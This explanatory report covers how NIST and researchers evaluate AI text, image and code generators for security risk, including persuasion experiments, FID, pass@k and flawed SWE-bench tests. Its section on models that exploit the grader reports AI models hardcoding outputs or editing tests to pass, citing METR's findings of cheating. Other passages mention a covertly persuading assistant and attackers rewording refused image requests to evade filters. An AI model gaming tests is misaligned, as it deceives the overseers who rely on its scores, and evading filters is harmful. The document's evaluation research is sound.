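NIST's 2026 challenge keeps the yes-or-no label for whether a text is AI-generated but adds a measure of whether the public would believe it. Generator teams submit working systems instead of finished texts. For each topic, prompter teams write one set of prompts meant to produce an accurate account and another meant to produce a misleading account that the public would believe. Detector teams give every text two scores, one for the likelihood that it is AI-generated and one for the share of the public that would believe its main message. NIST says the misleading texts can help train detectors to recognize such material.

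Teams must submit generators and detectors as sealed containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. NIST runs them on its own servers with a hidden test set and no network access, apart from approved connections to commercial models. In the pilot, detector teams had the test texts on their own computers and sent back scores, and one team submitted scores 92 times in the last round. With containers, a team can't study the test texts or ask a person to label them.

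The rules also limit teams to models of US origin and bar them from submitting an unmodified commercial model, although NIST will run some of these itself for comparison. An adversary can use any model it can download. The results will therefore provide little direct evidence about text from foreign open models, which an agency's filters may have to handle.

NIST uses its believability score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure two different things. A detector has to predict the share of people who would believe a text. NIST plans to check these predictions against ratings from human readers, who score how strongly they believe the text, from below 0.2 for strong disbelief to above 0.8 for strong belief. An average rating of 0.5 could mean that half of the readers are certain a story is true and half are certain it is false, or that every reader is unsure. The share of believers is 0.5 in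 the first case and 0 in the second. A story that convinces half of its readers is far more useful to a propagandist than one that leaves them all unsure, so NIST would need to report the spread of the ratings as well as their average.

NIST has published conflicting definitions of success. In June 2026, its web page still used wording from the September 2025 first version of the plan (NIST, 2025), although NIST had revised the plan in February.

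| | Plan, February 2026 | Web page, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator succeeds if AUC is | Close to 0.5 | 0.5 or lower |
| Generator succeeds if the Brier score is | Close to 0.25 | 0.25 or higher |
| Detector's believability scores should be | Low for inaccurate or misleading text | In line with how many people believe the text |
| Scored phases | July 27 to October 30 | No dates |

The web page's rule would count the pilot generator with the AUC of 0.0083 as a great success, but the February plan would not, because it ranks an AUC near 0.5 above one near 0. That ranking makes sense for a test of indistinguishability, but either result would suit a propagandist who only has to get past a filter, so a security evaluation should report both. The plan's Brier target is also useful. The pilot detector with the AUC of 0.4972 meets the AUC target almost exactly, but its Brier score with equal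 weights was about 0.50, which shows that the AI text had fooled it completely.

The web page has the better rule for believability. The February plan gives a detector credit for low scores on misleading text, whether or not people would believe it. A detector would therefore lose credit for correctly predicting that most readers would believe a false story, which is the kind of story an agency most needs to be warned about.

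Neither scored phase appears to have begun by late October 2026, when NIST still described dry-run submissions as coming soon. The challenge has therefore not yet produced evidence on whether software can predict what readers will believe.

### Measuring whether text changes minds

Researchers measure the effect of a text on belief with randomized experiments. They randomly assign people to a persuasive message or conversation, or to a control group that gets something neutral, and then ask everyone how strongly they agree with a statement. The effect is the difference between the two averages:

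Effect = average agreement in the persuasion group − average agreement in the control group

If the treatment and control groups average 58 and 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is 10 points. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people could have moved a lot, so this does not mean that 10 percent of people changed sides. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so the control group shows what people would have answered without the persuasion.

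*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by an estimated 15.9. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Among participants contacted again a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

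Models were most persuasive when they made the most factual claims. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be persuasive. However, the claims became less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, fact-checking software rated 62 percent of claims as accurate with the prompt to use facts and 78 percent with other prompts. The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

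The same experiments suggest an adversary would not need the best model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among at least a dozen candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point on average.

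An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without a comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, the first of which compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. Chatbots raised the share of people in favor of making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study instead.

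The comparison shows that a conversation can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but not that an AI is more persuasive than a person. The advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. A fairer test of the AI would have a human campaigner hold the same conversation. The experiment also did not confirm that prompting models to use facts generally makes them more persuasive. That prompt slightly helped three of the four models but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so a tester who tried only one prompt could easily rank the models wrongly.

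### From believability to behavior

Predicted believability, measured change in belief and actual behavior are different, and a text can score high on one and low on another. Suppose 20 percent of a control group believes a false claim about a minister, compared with 30 percent of a group that read a fabricated article. A perfectly accurate believability score for the article would be 0.3, which looks harmless, but the article raised belief by half. A true story that 90 percent of people already believed would score 0.9 without changing what they believe. A believability score has no control group, so it can't separate a text's effect from what readers already believed.

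The link between belief and behavior is weaker than it seems. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. Models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, without revealing this aim. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

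The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, these figures can't rule out a moderate link, and the 95 percent interval for the first runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. A direct comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

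One reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already had. An experiment that measured only attitudes would miss the supporters who were moved to act, and a foreign campaign to bring angry people onto the streets might depend on them. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and the results may not extend to riskier or more demanding actions.

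A larger weakness of these experiments is that the researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. Other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

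Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a rough translation into votes on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the covert method gained about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation gained 21 points.

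Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. This was despite the researchers adding news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who had such a conversation because of their group was about

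0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212. Timing also mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while days or weeks could pass between a covert argument and the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the corresponding effect was 0.14, though this group was not random.

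Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger from persuasive chatbots. Their study is good evidence for this when a company or government secretly changes a popular assistant's instructions, but it covered only one issue and used a deliberately restrained prompt. A more aggressive prompt might persuade more people, though it would also be easier to notice. Even with the restrained prompt, participants were slightly more likely to see the assistant as biased and less willing to recommend it or continue using it.

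The conclusion applies less well to attackers who start the conversation. Someone who emails an official to commit fraud, or uses a fake account to join an ongoing argument, does not have to wait for the subject to come up. In those cases, testers also need to measure how many messages reach their targets and how many targets reply, which an experiment that pays people to take part cannot show.

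## Scoring image and video generators

Image and video generators can supply profile photos for fake accounts and pictures or clips for false stories. Testers score them on four properties. Realism is whether the output looks like real photographs or footage. Prompt match is whether it shows what the user asked for. Variety is whether the outputs differ from one another as much as real images do. Consistency, which applies only to video, is whether people and objects stay the same from frame to frame and move as physics requires. A generator that returned the same excellent portrait for every request would be realistic, but would have no variety and would seldom match the prompt.

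### FID and the realism of a collection

There is no single correct picture of a young man with glasses, so a tester cannot mark a generated image against an answer key. The most common realism score instead compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The tester runs every image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into categories, and records 2,048 numbers, or features, from one of its last layers. For each collection, the tester then calculates the average of every feature and a covariance matrix, which shows how much the features vary and which ones vary together. FID treats the two collections as bell curves in many dimensions and measures how far apart they are:

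FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and Σᵣ are the averages and covariance matrix of the real images, μ₉ and Σ₉ are those of the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With only one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations (σ):

FID = (μᵣ − μ₉)² + (σᵣ − σ₉)²

If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. This is also the smallest average squared shift that turns one bell curve into the other. The best way to do this is to move each value x to 1 + 2x, a shift of 1 + x, and the average square of that shift is 2. FID is therefore a squared distance, despite its name. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea to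 a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

FID can't score a single image, because one image has no spread to compare. It also can't identify the bad images in a collection, and two very different collections can have an FID of 0 if their means and spreads match. But it is good at detecting gross damage. When Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, swirls or black rectangles to photographs of celebrities, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage.

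The number of images also affects FID. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the covariance matrix, and the errors tend to push FID upward. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this error on seven generators, with 300,000 images from each as a reference. On average, the usual calculation was off by about 3.6 with 10,000 images and 0.63 with 50,000, the standard number. The smaller error is almost as large as the FID of 0.72 that *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports for one generator.

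Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the error in FID depends on the generator, so one model can beat another just because its error is smaller, even when both are scored on the same number of images. They suggest calculating FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. Suppose FID is 8.6 with 10,000 images and 6.8 with 20,000. Doubling the sample roughly halves the error, so the drop of 1.8 means that about 1.8 of error remains and the true value is about 5.0. In their tests on seven generators, extrapolation cut the average error at 10,000 images from 3.6 to 0.21.

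The choice of network matters at least as much. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) found that FID changes even between different software libraries' copies of Inception. A different network can also reverse a ranking. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) introduces a method that beat competing methods in all nine comparisons when scored with features from DINOv2, a newer image network. When scored with features from another network, CLIP, and a related distance, it lost to two of them in one of the nine comparisons. The generator in that comparison was built on DINOv2 features, so CLIP gave the more independent score.

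More seriously, FID can improve while the images get worse. In *AdvFD* (2026), adding specially learned noise to a set of images lowered their FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left visible flaws. *Representation Fréchet Loss* reports that the best generators already have lower FIDs than real photographs held back for comparison, yet their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. Newer networks don't remove the problem. For *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), researchers trained a generator to match real images' DINOv2 features until it scored 1.01, against 1.00 for real photographs. A generated lizard became indistinguishable from a real one, but a typewriter kept obvious flaws. A low distance is better evidence of realism when it holds across several networks, including some the developer did not use in training.

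FID also depends on what the pictures show. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) had an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, take more steps to make each image. The images scored higher on ImageReward, an automated measure based on human preferences, but the change also raised FID, which means a worse score. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from the generator making more pictures with a single clear subject, while many of the real photographs were cluttered. An agency worried about fake photographs of protests would therefore need real photographs of protests for its comparison.

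### Separating variety from realism

A generator can get a poor FID because its images look fake or because they are all alike. *F?D* (2023) describes two measures that separate these faults. Precision measures the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall measures how much of the real images' range the generated ones cover. A generator that always returned the same realistic portrait would have perfect precision and almost no recall. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion* also reports the Vendi score, which works like a count of distinct images. Ten copies of one picture score 1, and ten pictures with nothing in common score 10. Variety matters when someone needs a thousand profile photos for fake accounts, but hardly at all for a single hoax photograph.

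### Checking the image against the prompt

The simplest measure of how well an image matches its prompt uses CLIP, a neural network trained on pairs of images and captions to convert both into lists of numbers that can be compared. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) defines the CLIP score as the cosine of the angle between the image's numbers and the prompt's, so a higher score means a closer match. The score is quick to compute but crude. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), images from two generators had higher CLIP scores than real photographs paired with their captions, although people thought the real photographs matched best.

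Question-answering checks are more informative. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) gives the example of TIFA, which uses software to answer questions about an image. For the prompt "young man with glasses looking upward to the sky", the questions could be whether the picture shows a man, whether he is young, wears glasses and is looking up, and whether the sky is visible. An image with four correct answers out of five scores 0.8, and the wrong answer shows what is missing. The result is only as reliable as the software that answers the questions.

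Testers can also give the image and prompt to a vision-language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts pictures, and ask it for a rating. It can detect faults that nobody wrote a question about, such as a sixth finger. But its ratings may change with the wording of the instructions, and it may miss the same details that the generator gets wrong. Testers therefore need to compare automated ratings with human ones before relying on the automated ratings. *NTIRE 2025 challenge on Text to Image Generation Model Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a contest between automated methods for scoring how well images match their prompts and for detecting structural faults.

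Text in a generated image is easier to check, because the tester can transcribe it and compare it with the prompt. IMG.LY, a design-software company, tested 26 models in *AI text rendering*, and 11 reproduced all the required text exactly. Below the top group, most errors were dropped words, stray characters and invented punctuation. A forger making a fake notice or identity card needs accurate text, but a model that gets it right only sometimes may be good enough, because the forger can discard the failures.

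### Turning votes into ratings

People are still the usual standard for judging automated scores. In a pairwise test, a voter sees two images or videos made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Software then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A common formula, borrowed from chess, gives the chance that A beats B as

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 400 means about 91 percent.

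A generator's rating depends on its opponents as well as the voters and prompts. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), from the image company Everypixel, reports a test with 13 production professionals. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage when the judges compared the two directly. This can happen when the overall ranking includes results against other models. If a generator beats another model 90 times in 100 and photographs beat that model only 75 times, the generator will get the higher rating even if it wins only half of its direct contests with photographs.

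Votes also measure which image people prefer, not which one they would believe. A voter may prefer a polished image to a blurred one that looks like a phone photo, although the blurred one would be more convincing as a witness's picture of an explosion. Direct tests of whether people can spot AI images are more relevant to security. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports accuracy close to guessing.

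### Video

The Fréchet video distance, the video version of FID, uses features from a network trained to recognize human actions. Lee and Kim describe an earlier experiment in which researchers distorted real videos in two ways. One set had the same distortion in every frame, while in the other the distortion changed from frame to frame, which made the video flicker. The flicker barely increased the distance. The distance was more sensitive to flicker when it was computed with features from a newer video network, VideoMAE-v2.

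VBench, which Huang, He and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids a single distance and scores 16 dimensions separately.

| VBench dimensions | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency, background consistency | Whether the main subject and the scene keep their appearance across frames |
| Temporal flickering | Abrupt changes between frames in scenes that should be still |
| Motion smoothness | Whether movement looks continuous |
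| Dynamic degree | How much movement there is |
| Aesthetic quality, imaging quality | How attractive the frames are, and whether they are free of blur and noise |
| Object class, multiple objects, color, spatial relationship, scene, human action | Whether the things in the prompt appear as described |
| Appearance style, temporal style, overall consistency | Whether the look, the camera movement and the video as a whole fit the prompt |

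A video of a still image would score very well on consistency and smoothness, so the dimensions have to be read together. Huang and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of videos on each dimension, and the models' win rates in these comparisons closely matched the automated scores. The comparisons covered only four models, all from 2023 or earlier, and the agreement may be weaker for current generators, whose faults are subtler. A 2025 successor, VBench-2.0, adds dimensions for human anatomy, physics and common sense.

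Physics-IQ, a benchmark from early 2025 by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, tests how well generated video follows physics by having a generator continue real footage. The researchers filmed 66 short scenes of events such as collisions and pouring liquids, each twice and from three angles. The generator receives the start of a scene, and software compares where, when and how much things move in its continuation with the rest of the real video. Two films of the same event never match perfectly, so the agreement between the two real takes counts as 100 percent. The best model in the original study scored about 30 percent. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10 percent, although its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to distinguish from real ones. By April 2025 an open model, Magi-1, had reached 56 percent, so the original scores are a poor guide to the generators of late 2026. The benchmark also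 penalizes a plausible continuation that differs from the real one, and it is less relevant to deepfakes that involve very little physics, such as a clip of a minister speaking at a desk.

### NIST's image-generator task

NIST's image task uses detectors to judge realism. Awad, Iyer and colleagues describe the task in *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators*. Teams receive short text descriptions of people in everyday settings, such as a young man looking at the sky, and their systems produce realistic images to match. Every image must be wholly synthetic, so the task excludes deepfakes that alter a real photograph.

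NIST (2025) allows up to 10 images per scenario. One is a baseline that must use NIST's wording unchanged. The others share a single prompt that the system has rewritten automatically, with up to two sample pictures attached, and each starts from a different random number. The images for a scenario must have different resolutions, and NIST removes their metadata (the file's record of how and when it was made) before detector teams receive them. These last two measures make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing a typical image size or file label.

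NIST scores the generators with AUC and BrierT, as in the text pilot. A generator succeeds if its AUC is 0.5 or less and its BrierT is close to 1. The metrics don't measure whether the output matches the prompt, so a convincing picture of the wrong scene could get full credit. They also don't include human judgments, although Majurski (2025) said in *NIST GenAI Challenge Announcement* that the aim was to find models that could deceive both people and the best detectors.

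In October 2026, the publications on NIST's program page covered only the text pilot and gave no image results. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that current detectors largely fail to identify images from modern commercial generators.

### Why average quality is a poor guide to risk

An attacker can make hundreds of images and use only the best one. Suppose the quality of each generator's images follows a bell curve. Generator A averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and generator B averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15. A would win about 74 percent of pairwise votes. But the best of 100 images is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about 83 for A and 98 for B. An attacker who can recognize a good fake would therefore do better with B.

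The same method works against detectors. If a detector catches 95 percent of a generator's images and each result is independent, there is about a 99 percent chance that at least one of 100 images will get through. The real chance may be much lower, because images from one generator often share the same traces. The attacker also needs access to the detector, or a similar one, to know which images pass. NIST's AUC covers all of a generator's images together and does not measure how much selection would help. A security test could instead give an attacker a fixed number of attempts and record whether any image gets past both the detector and a human reviewer.

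Impersonation also requires a likeness to a particular person, which none of the scores above measures. Even a flawless picture is useless for impersonating a minister if it doesn't look like him. Testers could use face-recognition software to compare the fake with genuine photographs, and ask people who know the minister whether they recognize him. Many fakes also start from a real photograph. To put a weapon in a protester's hand, for example, an attacker needs a tool that adds the weapon and leaves the face, crowd and street unchanged. A test of editing would have to score both the requested change and any unwanted changes to the rest of the picture.

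Quality scores also leave out refusals. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes the major platforms' restrictions on images of public figures as a patchwork. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main parties' candidates, according to Greene et al. (2025). That figure doesn't include requests that got past the safeguard or show how many people switched to another tool.

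Campaign groups have measured refusals more directly by submitting harmful requests themselves. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reports that popular tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of tests before the 2024 election. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated spring 2026 tests on six generators that October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Attackers can reword a refused request repeatedly, so a tester should try several versions before counting it as blocked. Attackers can also run an open model on their own computers, where a company's filters do not apply.

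## Measuring how well a model writes and tests code

Testers can run code, so scores for code are easier to produce and reproduce than scores for text or images. However, the scores are only as reliable as the tests, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

### Functional tests and pass@k

A functional test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. For a function that should add two integers, one test might check that add(2, 3) returns 5. The tester prepares several tests for each problem, gives the model the specification but not the tests, and counts a program as correct if it passes every test.

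The same prompt can produce a correct program on one occasion and a faulty one on the next, so testers collect several programs for each problem. They usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct. If a model writes n programs and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. With 10 programs, of which 3 are correct,

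pass@1 = 1 − 7 / 10 = 0.30

pass@5 = 1 − 21 / 252 ≈ 0.92

because there are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 programs, and 21 of them use only the seven faulty ones. A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. It treats 0.3 as the model's exact success rate, and with few samples it comes out too low on average. Researchers at OpenAI published the better formula in 2021 with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

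Testers calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results, so two models with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. A model that solves every problem in three of 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@5 of 0.92. A model that always solves three in 10 problems and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 0.30, but its pass@5 is still 0.30 because extra attempts don't help.

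The right value of k depends on whether the user can recognize a correct program. A programmer without good tests would have to read all five programs to find the one that works, so pass@1 better reflects that person's experience. An attacker quickly finds out whether a break-in program has worked and can tolerate many failures, so a high pass@100 matters even if pass@1 is close to zero.

### NIST's pilot, in which models write the tests

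In most code benchmarks, people write the tests and a model writes the program. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot): Code Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Fontana, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which a model instead receives a specification and writes tests that should work on any program meant to satisfy it.

NIST (2025) prepared 50 specifications, some of them adapted from HumanEval and a similar benchmark. Forty describe a single function of at most 15 lines, and 10 describe one or two functions of at most 30 lines each. For every specification, NIST holds three programs that the model never sees. One is correct, one contains a deliberate error that affects some valid input, and one lacks the checks that should reject invalid input. Programmers call this method mutation testing. Each team must submit tests that its model generated from NIST's prompt and from at least one prompt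 of the team's own. The team may reformat the model's output but may not add tests written by people.

NIST illustrates the scoring with a specification for add(x, y), which must return the sum of two integers and raise a TypeError, Python's error for the wrong kind of data, if either input is not an integer. The second program in the example returns x + 2y, and the third returns x + y without checking the inputs.

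The sample test in the plan checks that add(2, 3) returns 5 and that add("abc", 5) raises a TypeError. It catches the second program, which returns 8 for add(2, 3). It doesn't catch the third, which lacks a type check, because Python raises a TypeError anyway when a program adds text to a number. Calling add("abc", "def") would catch the missing check, because Python can join two pieces of text and the third program therefore returns "abcdef" instead of raising an error. The sample on NIST's web page uses this stronger call.

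NIST gives each system five scores. Four are percentages of problems, and the fifth is average line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during a test. For the addition problem, the two versions of the test compare as follows.

| What NIST scores | Test with add("abc", 5) | Test with add("abc", "def") |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes on the correct program | Yes | Yes |
| It also catches the deliberate error | Yes | Yes |
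| It also catches the missing check | No | Yes |
| It does all this with full line coverage | No | Yes |
| Line coverage of the correct program | 100% | 100% |

The plan's scoring appendix lists the weaker test's line coverage as 33 percent, which appears to be a mistake. The correct program has a line that checks the inputs, one that raises the error and one that returns the sum, and the test's two calls together run all three.

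Full line coverage therefore shows that every line ran, but not that the test would fail if a line were wrong or missing. Running the tests on deliberately faulty programs is a better check, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to insert. Even the stronger test would miss a version of add that rejects text but accepts 3.5.

The scoring also creates a trade-off between caution and thoroughness. A test that checks nothing gets full marks on the first score, while a single wrong check makes the whole test for that problem incorrect. If a model writes 20 independent checks, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent.

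A check can also count as wrong because the specification is unclear. Python treats the value True as the integer 1, so a model might reasonably write a check that add(True, 2) returns 3. NIST's correct program rejects True, so that check would fail. For the second round, which opened in December 2025, NIST rewrote its specifications to remove ambiguity about such edge cases. It also raised the limit on submissions from one to 10 a day. Scores could therefore have improved between rounds even if the models had not.

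NIST scheduled preliminary results for September 2025 and March 2026 and shows scores on an online scoreboard, but in October 2026 its program page listed no report on the code pilot. According to a note, the scoreboard's columns for catching faults count only programs with correct tests, which leaves unclear whether the percentages are out of all problems or only those with correct tests. If a system writes correct tests for 25 of the 50 problems and catches the fault in 20 of those, its score could be 40 percent (20 of 50) or 80 percent (20 of 25).

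Scores on programs this small are weak evidence of how well a model would test a banking system or military software. Scale Labs applies the same idea to a real codebase, using a mutation test and a language model that judges the tests.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, moved coding tests for models from short exercises to real software. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change the project's developers made in response. The model receives the report and the code from before that change. The model's change must pass tests that the old code failed, as well as older tests that check nothing else has broken.

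Some of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connected the benchmark to safety decisions, because the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Scores on the new benchmark soon became standard in announcements of new models.

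By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems.

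- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct code. One test required a function named get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

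The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a model had trouble with, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent, so the leading models had almost no room left for legitimate improvement.

Some models were also passing tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes in training. This is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI found signs of it in every leading model it examined. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and solution when given only the problem's identification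 number.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the motive may be partly strategic, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI published examples from its own model as well as from Anthropic's and Google's, and anyone can compare the faulty tests with the problem descriptions.

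The February audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding weak tests, which accept wrong code. OpenAI's next audit was better suited to finding them. It examined SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that the company had recommended and on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents and human engineers searched the benchmark's 731 public tasks for faults. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and the engineers found 34.1 percent. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

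These figures imply that the top score was inflated. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70 percent. The other 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. A pass on one of those could reflect a weak test, a lucky guess about a hidden requirement, or a memorized solution.

### Models that exploit the grader

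A model can also pass a test by exploiting or changing it instead of solving the problem. If the model has access to the test, and the only check on addition is add(2, 3), it can write a program that returns 5 for every input. If it can edit files in the test environment, it may be able to change the test. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and a trick that passes earns the same reward as a real solution.

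METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR now uses language models and keyword searches to find test runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them before it settles the scores.

Testers then have to decide how to count the cheating. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success and 40 percent if it counts as failure. If the tester drops the three cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent. The 70 percent figure overstates the skill the test was meant to measure, but 40 percent may understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut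 had not been there. With enough cheating, the counting rule can affect the score more than the model's ability does. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and treats this as a case of cheating.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's judgment

Code that passes sound tests may still be unacceptable to a project's human maintainers, who decide which changes go into it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Their reasons included poor quality and not following the project's conventions.

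Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the code works, its style, the quality of the model's own tests, and whether the model changed more than it needed to. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the solution meets.

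Cognition released the current version, *FrontierCode 2.0*, in October 2026. Its prompts specify less than those of most benchmarks. For example, a report may describe a bug in one part of a program when a neighboring part has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both. The benchmark also includes security patches. Cognition's reviewers checked the reference solutions closely, and in 80 percent of the tasks the final version differs from the change the project originally accepted. During one automated check, an agent found a security flaw in a project's accepted code.

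| Model, at its best setting | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
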